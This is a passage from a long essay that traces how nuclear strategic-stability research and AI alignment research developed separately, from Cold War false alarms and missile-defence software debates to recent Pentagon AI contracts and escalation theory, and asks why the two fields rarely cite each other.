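
Limiting missile defences was useful only if Moscow accepted the same reasoning. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, Western scientists often expected to win over their Eastern colleagues by logical argument. A few years later, RAND analysts saw no interest in technical arms control among Soviet military planners. Private meetings gave scientists more time to make the case. The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina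 and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group, named after the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965. Adler sees the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as the result of these exchanges.

The experts' influence is hard to judge. In his notes, Adler lists other reasons for Moscow to sign: it feared American technology, wanted formal equality with the United States and hoped to save money. Some of his evidence also comes from people with a stake in the story, including Schelling, who commented on the article. But his account does explain why arms control became a field whose members wrote for officials, since they needed officials to act.

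Adler quotes Schelling's 1969 testimony to Congress, which looked back over a decade of work. Schelling said experts had come to see accidental war as mainly a problem of "information and decision rather than sheer mechanical accident". This was an advance, because a faulty radar starts a war only if somebody believes its warning. But this view may also have given strategists a reason to leave the machines to engineers.

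### Computer scientists and accidental war in the 1980s

The engineers had several reasons to worry by the early 1980s. American warning computers had falsely reported Soviet attacks. Maas and colleagues recount that the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence. In 1983, President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles that would depend on software more complex than any yet written. One late-1980s project used expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles.

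Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of a 1981 electronic mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and became the main organization of critics. Other critics included Virginia Schaefer of High Technology Professionals for Peace, whose *'Launch On Warning'* discusses computer errors and is named after the policy of firing missiles before the enemy's have landed. Jonathan Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects pieces from 1985 to 1987, including a report on an MIT debate in which four prominent computer scientists argued about missile-defence software.

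The best-known critic of the missile shield was David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on Navy aircraft and still advised the Navy. In 1985 he resigned from a panel that was to identify the shield's computing problems and submitted a set of essays, which became Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He insisted that his conclusions did not rest on political judgements. He argued that the designers could not know in advance what missiles and decoys the enemy would send, and could not test the system under real conditions. A nuclear attack would also be over before anyone could correct a mistake. In one essay, he concluded that AI would not solve the problem.

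In a July 1985 letter, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", accused such critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the shield (McCarthy, 1985). He wrote in a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. This left much of Parnas's case unanswered, because verification only shows that a program meets its specification, and Parnas doubted that anyone could write a correct specification for an attack nobody had seen.

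Both men appear in an August 1985 issue of the RISKS Forum, a mailing list on computer dangers that Peter Neumann (1985) moderated. The same issue included Cliff Johnson's piece "Can a Computer Declare War?" Johnson sued the secretary of defense over the question. He argued that launch on warning would leave the president too little time to decide and would take away Congress's power to declare war.

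*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, by the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987), came closest to joining the two fields. Borning reconstructs the false alarm of 3 June 1980, when screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon afterwards many more. The crews of about 100 B-52 bombers started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The duty officers compared notes and found that their command posts were receiving different information and that the main warning centre had no sign of an attack. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

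The warning centre tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same form as a real warning, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles. When a single chip failed, the computer filled that field with random digits, and the system had none of the standard checks that would have caught the error.

Borning thought the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles, because people had time to doubt the machines. He was more afraid of the same fault during a crisis, when officers would be slower to dismiss the warning. The Soviet Union might also see American bombers preparing and raise its own alert, which the Americans would then see. He therefore treated the warning systems and weapons of both countries as one interacting system, an idea he took from the strategist Paul Bracken.

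Borning's dispute with the physicist Richard Garwin shows what a computer scientist could add. Garwin had proposed a way to launch about 50 missiles on warning alone, and calculated the risk that random noise would imitate the coded order to fire. He found that even with a thousand stray signals a minute, the danger would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the arithmetic but calls it "most misleading", because it covers one failure and ignores many others. For example, the satellites that triggered the launch might be wrong. Garwin planned to launch the missiles unarmed and arm them later by radio, but Soviet officers would still see 50 missiles coming towards them.

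Borning considered errors in a system's specification the worst kind, because the people who write it must foresee every circumstance. On 5 October 1960, five months after Wiener's essay appeared, the American warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. Brian Cantwell Smith, a founder of the computer professionals' group, also used this case to argue more broadly about the limits of such specifications. Borning went further than most software engineers and asked how far anyone can write down what they intend, or what they should have intended. Alignment researchers took up that question about fifteen years later.

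Few of them seem to have known that he had asked it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites neither Borning nor Parnas, and Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on safety doesn't cite Borning either. The incidents are better known than the analysis. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War* retells a case of the kind Borning studied, to argue for taking missiles off high alert. Parnas's resignation became a teaching case in computing ethics, as Bowyer (2002) describes. Some later writers on AI risk, such as Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika in 2022, draw on safety engineering and the study of accidents in complex systems, so part of the tradition may have reached alignment research through that work.

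One reason is that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had no successor in this line of work. It turned to privacy and the internet when the Cold War ended, and it dissolved in 2013. The engineering argument continued mostly in nuclear policy. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* calls AI an "unassurable" technology and recommends keeping it out of nuclear command altogether. Anyone who accepts that advice has little need for research on how to train AI systems well.

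### From forums to laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In his early work, he asked what goals to give a machine that could improve itself until it far surpassed its makers. The discussion took place on mailing lists and blogs and, from 2009, on LessWrong, which he founded. Many people joined it without a degree or an academic post.

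*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, contains a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky and a chapter on nuclear war by Joseph Cirincione, an arms control specialist. Yudkowsky even uses a military example to explain how a system can learn the wrong thing. In a story that is probably a legend, researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army, and it passes its tests. They then discover that it has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks happened to be taken on cloudy days. A stability researcher might have asked how an adversary would react to learning that its camouflaged tanks could be detected.

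Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these concerns to a wide audience. It also uses nuclear history, including the years when only the United States had the bomb, to consider how a country or company far ahead in AI might behave. The book therefore gave alignment researchers more reason to read about the nuclear politics of 1946 than about contemporary missile warning, which it gave them little reason to study.

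*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* changed the subject again in 2016, to accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They used an office-cleaning robot as their running example and set out five problems that researchers could study through experiments on existing systems. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Dario Amodei, an author of both papers, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021.

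The laboratories brought salaries, computing power and models to test. They also changed what counted as a result. In the forum years, a good argument could settle a question, at least for a while. By the 2020s, most alignment papers reported an experiment, and historical cases and theories about how governments behave in a crisis were hard to fit into that format.

In a 2024 study of AI safety's "epistemic culture", which Wang draws on, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call the field an epistemic community, the term Adler used for the arms controllers. They trace its roots to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and to the study of existential risk. They say four activities hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, technical research, and prize competitions. The study opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence*,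 joins the online debates, takes a job at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. The student never has a reason to meet anyone from security studies.

The comparison with Adler shows that the two groups had to convince different people. Arms controllers had to persuade governments, including a hostile one, while alignment researchers first had to persuade the people who built AI systems, and could do so by going to work with them. Ahmed and colleagues criticise the alignment community's influence. Their study deliberately excludes neighbouring groups, so it doesn't show how much contact the community had with nuclear experts.

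Some members have noticed the resemblance. A link post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends Adler's article and likens the arms controllers to the post's readers, though it mistakenly credits the article to the psychologist Alfred Adler. A commenter, evidently Matthijs Maas, replied with a link to his 2019 article, which drew on Adler's work for lessons on governing military AI. The post itself presents the arms controllers mainly as an example of how experts can influence powerful institutions.

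### Two open letters in 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce catastrophic risks, issued two open letters in 2015. Many prominent people signed both, including Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. If the two subjects separated afterwards, ignorance or dislike is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason.

The letter of January 2015 called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It followed a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together academics, people from AI companies and writers on existential risk. Musk gave $10 million, and by July the institute had awarded about $7 million of it to 37 projects. Most were in computer science, and their results appeared in machine-learning conferences and journals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites the letter as an earlier call for work on safety.

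The letter of July 2015 called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The institute released it at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. It warned of an arms race that would make such weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. Its natural audience was the governments that had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks became more formal in 2017, when Russell and the institute went to Geneva to show *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small drones that hunt down students and politicians.

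So the first letter drew in mainly computer scientists, the second drew in mainly diplomats, lawyers and campaigners, and neither drew in specialists in deterrence. The Geneva talks concern conventional weapons, so AI in nuclear command was outside their scope, and delegates spent much of their time on human control and the laws of war. The second letter mentioned an arms race, but it warned mainly that the weapons would spread, not that one nuclear power might disarm another.

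The question that interests stability researchers did appear in January, though. A paper by Russell and two colleagues, published with the first letter, listed topics for research. Its law and ethics topics included whether autonomous weapons might lead to "accidental" battles or wars, while verification and control were listed under computer science. Anyone who followed these headings would have treated accidental war as a legal question and system design as an engineering one.

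The separation was not complete. One of the 37 grants went to Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of war, for a project on autonomous weapons and human control. Horowitz and colleagues cite a briefing paper she co-wrote for the 2016 Geneva talks. This connects the first letter to a study of nuclear stability, but through the debate on autonomous weapons rather than technical alignment research.

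### AI and nuclear weapons after 2018

When stability researchers turned to modern AI, they invited AI researchers from the start. RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, and Geist and Lohn based their 2018 study on them. Of the 19 participants at the second workshop, in San Francisco, seven said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. Geist and Lohn remark that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues.

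The groups disagreed about whether AI would let a country find its enemy's mobile missiles. One group, mostly nuclear experts, thought it would. Another, which included an expert on neural networks that generate fake images, thought missile crews would always be able to fool the AI. The question came up again at the third workshop, in Arlington, but the participants did not agree, possibly because most did not know the techniques well.

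Geist and Lohn conclude that such a system could be dangerous even if it worked badly, because a country that fears for its missiles may act on that fear. They back this with an unpublished RAND model. Even a well-tracked launcher can drive away while a weapon is in flight. With a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three large warheads from a Trident submarine missile to be sure of hitting one launcher, but only one or two cruise missiles fired from close by. States could therefore agree to keep such weapons at a distance, which would be easier to check than the quality of each other's software.

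They also consider an AI that advises leaders on escalation. One optimistic proposal is to share the adviser's algorithm with the adversary, which might make miscalculation less likely but would also show the adversary exactly how far it could go. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a news report on the study, described the danger as AI's potential to encourage people to take apocalyptic risks. Schelling had made a similar point to Congress in 1969.

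The study sets superintelligence aside. Geist and Lohn, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reason that superintelligent machines would either save humanity or destroy it, and nuclear policy would hardly matter. They concentrate on AI that is very capable but still makes mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deals with such systems and had been out for nearly two years, but they don't cite it. They do cite several papers on poisoned training data and manipulated images. They seem to have looked to machine learning much more for ways an enemy could make a system fail than for ways it could fail on its own.

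Lohn and Geist (2018) drew the distinction more sharply a few days later in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability*. They wrote that today's AI is "a far cry" from computers that become self-aware and turn on their creators. That was a fair description of AI in 2018, but it let readers think alignment was the study of rebellious machines, when much of the field had already moved on to studying badly chosen objectives and how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions.

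SIPRI ran the largest project on the new subject. The first volume, SIPRI (2019), has chapters on early warning, command and control, and American and Russian nuclear forces. It began a region-by-region survey that ended with *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020). Dividing the work by region suited a literature about states and made room for experts from the countries concerned.

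In December 2019 Horowitz and colleagues still called the effect of AI on nuclear stability understudied. They named three exceptions: Geist and Lohn's study, a 2017 SIPRI report on autonomous weapons, and a paper from Technology for Global Security. All three came from organizations that work on security. Horowitz and colleagues also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* beside the phrase "the control problem", Bostrom's name for keeping a superintelligence in check, although that paper deals with present-day machines.

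## Why do they still rarely cite each other?

Separate origins explain why the two fields had little contact at first, but not why they still rarely cite each other. RAND brought people from both fields together in 2017, and the open literature in each has grown large since then. Several explanations are plausible, and most could be true at once. Each implies different circumstances in which authors would start citing the other field, and a few such cases already exist.

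### Each field holds the other's subject constant

Stability researchers usually treat an AI system as a tool with known properties and ask what states will do once they own it. Alignment researchers usually take the user's aims as given and ask whether the system will pursue them. Each group can make considerable progress without the other's work. For example, two rival states would still face a security dilemma if both owned a warning aid that did exactly what its officers wanted, and a warning aid with a bad training objective would be no better if the states were allies.

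A false-alarm calculation shows what each side leaves out. Let *b* be the chance, before any alarm sounds, that an attack is under way, *d* the chance that the aid detects a real attack, and *a* the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is genuine is *bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*a*). If *b* is one in a thousand, *d* is 99 per cent and *a* is 0.1 per cent, an alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being genuine. A strategist can then ask how a frightened leader would respond to that figure.

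But suppose that *a* came from tests in quiet years, and that exercises and dispersing bombers raise it to 1 per cent in a crisis. The same alarm then has only about a 9 per cent chance of being genuine. The strategist took *a* from the engineers as a fixed number, but alignment researchers study how such numbers change under distribution shift. They, in turn, need the strategist's help to set the penalty for a false alarm.

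If this explanation were enough, papers about the same kind of machine would often cite each other, even if most other papers in the two fields did not. Geist and Lohn's RAND study does not fit this pattern well, since it covered the same kind of AI as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* without citing that paper. Geist and Lohn also arrived at Wiener's premise independently, and people who work on unrelated problems seldom reinvent each other's ideas. One study cannot refute a general explanation, but this one shows that a shared subject is not enough to produce a citation.

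### Experiments and archives

The two fields use different kinds of evidence. Alignment researchers mostly train a model, change something and measure the result, and anyone with the same model can repeat the test. Stability researchers can't rerun Able Archer 83 with a different warning system, so they rely on archives, interviews, comparisons between a handful of crises, and formal models whose assumptions they defend by argument. A machine-learning reviewer may see no data in such work, while a historian may doubt that a model's score on invented dilemmas is relevant to how a head of government would act with ten minutes to decide.

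The citation record fits this explanation fairly well. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book of arguments, drew on nuclear history, while the technical papers that followed it cite little or no stability research. But both fields use game theory, and they still rarely cite each other. Anyone who can follow a mathematical model of companies racing to build AI can also follow Jervis's Stag Hunt, yet Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on safety cites two papers on AI races and not Jervis.

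Computer science itself provides better evidence against both explanations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in a publication about AI and politics, reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text. They say newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a neural network's internal computations, tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The two groups study the same models in much the same way. If alignment researchers overlook work this close to their own, differences of subject and method can't be the only reasons they overlook Schelling.

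### Forums, journals and secrets

The article puts much of the blame on how the field communicates. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers therefore post preprints or write for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

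In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues. They say that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, that they don't know how to write such papers, and that they are too busy. Researchers who write only for their colleagues have little reason to cite anyone else. Outsiders also find it hard to join the discussion on the Alignment Forum, which admits authors only once existing members trust them. Its moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough. A deterrence scholar would first have to earn members' trust, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

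Stability research has its own barriers. A journal article can take more than a year to appear, by which time the models it describes are obsolete. Officers who know how a warning system has failed are usually not allowed to publish what they know. AI companies also keep secrets. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review of papers as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, and said it influenced which projects people were willing to start. A study of how a company's own model behaves in a simulated nuclear crisis might well be hard to get through such a review.

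Publishing speed is a good explanation for outdated descriptions of AI in stability articles, but it doesn't explain well why alignment papers leave out Schelling and Jervis, whose main works had been available for decades. *War on the Rocks* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also publish quickly. Sharing a venue doesn't guarantee contact between fields either, as Roytburg and Miller found for AI safety and AI ethics.

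A more modest version of this explanation, that people cite what their colleagues share, remains plausible. This version would be false if alignment papers in academic journals cited stability research as rarely as forum posts do. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

### Money, clearance and reluctance

According to Transformer, US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so non-profits in the field depend on private donors, many with ties to effective altruism. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with "transformative AI". It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticises a community that Coefficient Giving helps to fund.

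The strategic risks of military AI attract much less interest from donors. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* finds that the largest organisations working on autonomous weapons concentrate on humanitarian harm. The few people who study automation bias or strategic stability receive even less money. The report recommends funding their research and confidence-building measures rather than campaigns for a ban. Founders Pledge advises donors, so it has a reason to describe causes as neglected. Its recommendation also shows that donors who worry about human survival could have learned about stability research from their own advisers, so their priorities may reflect the gap between the two fields as much as cause it.

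Security clearance is a harder obstacle to remove. Researchers need classified data to test a real military warning aid, but American clearances normally go only to US citizens, and one of alignment research's two main centres is London. Most alignment researchers study public models instead, so they can say little about the systems that most worry stability scholars.

Some AI researchers also want nothing to do with armed forces. The AI for Peace workshop took place in April 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Its call for papers excluded work that promotes or improves military AI, defence research without a critical, ethical or governance perspective, and alignment research with no connection to conflict or peace. Authors could publish anonymously because the topic was sensitive. The workshop invited Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna, prominent critics of the AI industry, and Joseph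 Redmon, who gave up computer vision research partly over its military uses. A deterrence scholar who thinks some weapons help keep the peace might have felt out of place there, and so might a specialist in training methods.

If reluctance and clearance were the main reasons, alignment researchers at companies with defence contracts would cite stability research noticeably more than those at universities. The main American contracts date from July 2025, so it is too early to tell whether they do.

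### Laws and summits that leave the military out

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Negotiators settled this wording late in their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, which predicts that national security will be hard to tell apart from public security. According to *Recital 24*, the exemption exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and because public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

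Whether the Act applies depends on how a system is used. A developer that offers a system for both civilian and military purposes must make it comply, but the Act doesn't cover an army's use of it. If an army lends its own system to the police, the police must make sure it complies. A general-purpose model in a command centre might therefore meet every civilian requirement even though the Act required nobody to ask how it might affect a crisis.

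The exclusion in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) is blunter: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope". A separate clause lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as these respect international law and democratic institutions. As the European Commission (2025) points out, the defence exclusion follows the Council's 1949 Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work in general. The exclusion therefore didn't require a judgement about whether military AI was dangerous.

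Governments also discuss the two subjects at different meetings. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023, and Britain started a series of AI safety summits at Bletchley Park nine months later. Seoul hosted a summit from each series in 2024, four months apart. According to SIPRI, the third REAIM summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. India's AI Impact Summit was scheduled for the same month.

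The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific report. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covers the most capable general-purpose systems and the risks that arise at the frontier of their abilities. Because this scope depends on the kind of system and not on who uses it, it can include a language model used by an intelligence analyst but not a purpose-built missile tracker. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which came out in November, has a narrower scope. It calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them, citing its research focus.

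These exclusions probably do more to preserve the gap than they did to create it. The AI Act dates from 2024, when alignment researchers had already been working for two decades without drawing on Schelling. Many researchers in both fields are American, and the United States has no equivalent law. Still, Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect a field's borders to matter more once journals, conferences and funding bodies adopt them. A researcher who hopes to influence how regulators apply the AI Act, for example, has little reason to use a military example.

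### The case for a division of labour

The lack of citations between the two fields may be mostly sensible. A deterrence specialist who spends a year learning to train models has a year less for archival research. Researchers make progress by dividing problems where the connections are weakest. An aircraft designer needs to know how much thrust an engine gives, not how metallurgists chose its alloys. Similarly, a strategist may need only the false-alarm rate, and an alignment researcher only the penalty for a false alarm. A few intermediaries can pass such figures between the fields, and the 43 works that Hatz reviewed suggest that governance researchers already pass some ideas in one direction.

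Most pairs of papers from the two fields would gain nothing from citing each other. A method for interpreting neurons doesn't depend on Schelling's work, nor does an estimate of how many missile launchers survive a first strike depend on how chatbots are trained. Shallow borrowing can also do harm, since a bad analogy with nuclear weapons may mislead more than none.

An alignment researcher who believes AI has no place in nuclear command may also refuse, on moral grounds, to make it work better there, because generals are more likely to buy a tool they trust.

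Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence". It is one of four ways they think AI safety and AI ethics can deal with their differences, along with radical confrontation, disengagement and "critical bridging". For alignment and stability research, the difference between coexistence and disengagement is important because a division of labour works only if somebody puts the parts together, and nobody does this when the two fields are disengaged.

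The argument is weakest where each side's numbers depend on the other's. In the loop of alerts that Borning feared, the adversary's reaction to one alarm can help set off the next, which one field can't describe to the other in a single figure. Google DeepMind's paper leaves such structural risks to new norms and institutions, and strategists often take error rates from engineers, so both fields can easily leave the loop unstudied. The false report about the Chinese ship raises a similar problem, because it falls to alignment researchers to explain why a model produces a confident answer from poor evidence and to stability researchers to explain why forces prepared to act on it.

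*When Peace Becomes an Externality*, a paper at the ICLR workshop, compares AI safety, AI ethics and research on AI for peace. It argues more broadly that the dominant approaches treat peace as an externality, an effect that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. The paper says peace should guide the design of the technology, but these approaches leave it to those who later apply or regulate the technology. Research on peace then has little influence on work that ends up in weapons.

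This argument concerns the assumptions of whole fields and doesn't measure what researchers do. Peace is a different goal from strategic stability, which may depend on keeping nuclear weapons. But the paper has the order of events right, since developers have usually settled what a warning aid's training rewards by the time a strategist sees it.

### Commercial models in military use

Alignment researchers can no longer reply that armed forces use other kinds of machine. In July 2025, the US defence department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and all four agreements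 provide for a two-way exchange of information.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", as Peter Quaranto writes for the Kroc Institute. The same month he told the defence department to include the phrase "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the "any lawful use" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of its model, Claude, a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's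 products removed from its systems within 180 days.

Other companies' models replaced Claude. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including all the work on Maven, a military data and targeting system. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) also suggests that everyday use remains limited. One official said 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems.

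The courts have ruled differently on parallel designations under two laws. A federal judge in California ruled against the government in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026)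 wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

OpenAI has had a quieter dispute. A contract document in Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

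How often a model refuses depends largely on its training, which alignment researchers study, but in these disputes the designers and the users whose intentions the model should serve wanted different things. The claim that the two fields study different objects is now much weaker for such models, because states are using the models that alignment papers study. If that claim were the main reason the fields rarely cite each other, citations between them should soon increase.

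So far the disputes have given people little reason to read about deterrence, because Anthropic's two prohibitions concern autonomous killing and domestic surveillance, not nuclear command or escalation. There are small signs of interest elsewhere. The NeurIPS 2026 programme includes *AI for Peace*, a workshop by Garcia, Impett and colleagues on how armed forces adapt machine-learning research, possibly without the researchers' knowledge. The *Peace & Security* section of the online magazine AI Frontiers publishes essays on neutral countries in the AI race and on the theft of advanced models. The workshop is closer to AI ethics and the magazine to AI governance, so neither yet connects deterrence theory with the design of training methods.

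The contracts may also let engineers and officers learn a great deal from each other, but much of what they learn will be classified or commercially confidential, so no one will be able to cite it.

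## How does inadvertent escalation appear in both fields?

Both fields have tried to explain how a catastrophe can happen even when no machine breaks and nobody makes a reckless decision. Stability researchers study this as inadvertent escalation, in which one side deliberately takes an action without knowing that it crosses the other side's line. Alignment researchers usually discuss it under multi-agent risks, the dangers that arise when several AI systems interact. The two ideas overlap, and the references in each field's papers give some clues about whether one field borrowed from the other.

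### Posen's argument

Suppose the crisis over the strait has become a conventional war, and one side destroys the other's coastal radar. The escalation is inadvertent if the government ordered the strike to protect its own aircraft and did not know that the other side also used the radar to detect nuclear missiles. It is deliberate if the government wanted to show that it would go further unless the other side backed down. It is accidental if the pilot meant to hit an empty barracks next door. Horowitz and colleagues use "accidental" for escalatory acts that a state never meant to commit, whether because of a technical fault, human error or poor control over its forces.

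Escalation can be deliberate but based on a false belief. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, gives the example of a third party that hacks a state's nuclear command system while posing as someone else. The deceived state may then retaliate. Jervis uses "inadvertent" more broadly, for wars that states could have avoided without giving up their core values.

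Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, worried about targets like the radar. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Posen (1982) warned that a major conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions they "neither intend nor wish to make". In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) applied the argument to air, land and sea warfare between NATO and the Soviet bloc.

The argument starts with NATO and the Soviet Union fighting a conventional war that neither wants to turn nuclear. NATO attacks radars, missile batteries and command posts to protect its aircraft over enemy territory, but some of these targets also warn Soviet leaders of a nuclear attack or carry their orders to nuclear forces. In the seas north of Norway, NATO hunts Soviet submarines to protect its Atlantic convoys, and some of the submarines it sinks carry nuclear missiles. Each operation makes sense as part of a conventional war,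 but to Moscow they look like an attempt to destroy the Soviet nuclear deterrent and blind its warning system, as a state would do before a nuclear first strike. Soviet leaders may raise their alert level, let local commanders decide when to fire, or fire some weapons before they lose them. NATO's leaders, who don't realise what they have done, may then see an unprovoked nuclear threat.

The danger of inadvertent escalation depends partly on military plans, which governments can change. In one chapter, Posen compares two ways NATO could protect its convoys. "Offensive" sea control would attack submarines near their home ports, while "defensive" sea control would guard a line farther south and leave most Soviet missile submarines alone.

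The problem has outlasted the Soviet Union. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* lists among today's dangers non-nuclear technologies that threaten or appear to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. It singles out the United States as a developer of these technologies.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper, Schelling (1958) studied how frightened a government must be before it fires first. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a man who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

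In a simple example, each government can strike or hold. The table gives the cost to one of them.

| | The other side holds | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds** | 0 | 100 |
| **This side strikes** | 40 | 60 |

If *p* is the chance that the other side strikes, a government's expected loss is 100*p* if it holds back and 40(1 − *p*) + 60*p* if it strikes. The two losses are equal when *p* is 40/(40 + 100 − 60), or 50 per cent. Above that, even a government that prefers peace to every other outcome does better by striking.

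Now suppose the government's missiles are easy to find and destroy, so being struck while holding means a loss of 180. The threshold falls to 40/(40 + 180 − 60), or 25 per cent. The government now needs much less evidence to conclude that it should attack, although it is no more aggressive than before. An opponent could cause this change by learning to track the government's mobile launchers, even if it didn't intend to use that ability.

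Schelling also gives a general formula that weighs the loss from attacking by mistake against the loss from mistakenly holding back. In the second case these are 40 and 120, and 40/(40 + 120) is again 25 per cent. The penalties for false alarms and missed attacks set the warning aid's threshold in the same way, but its designers treat the chance of attack as a fact about the world that they can estimate more accurately with better sensors. For Schelling, that chance depends on another government's decision, which depends in turn on what that government expects its opponent to do.

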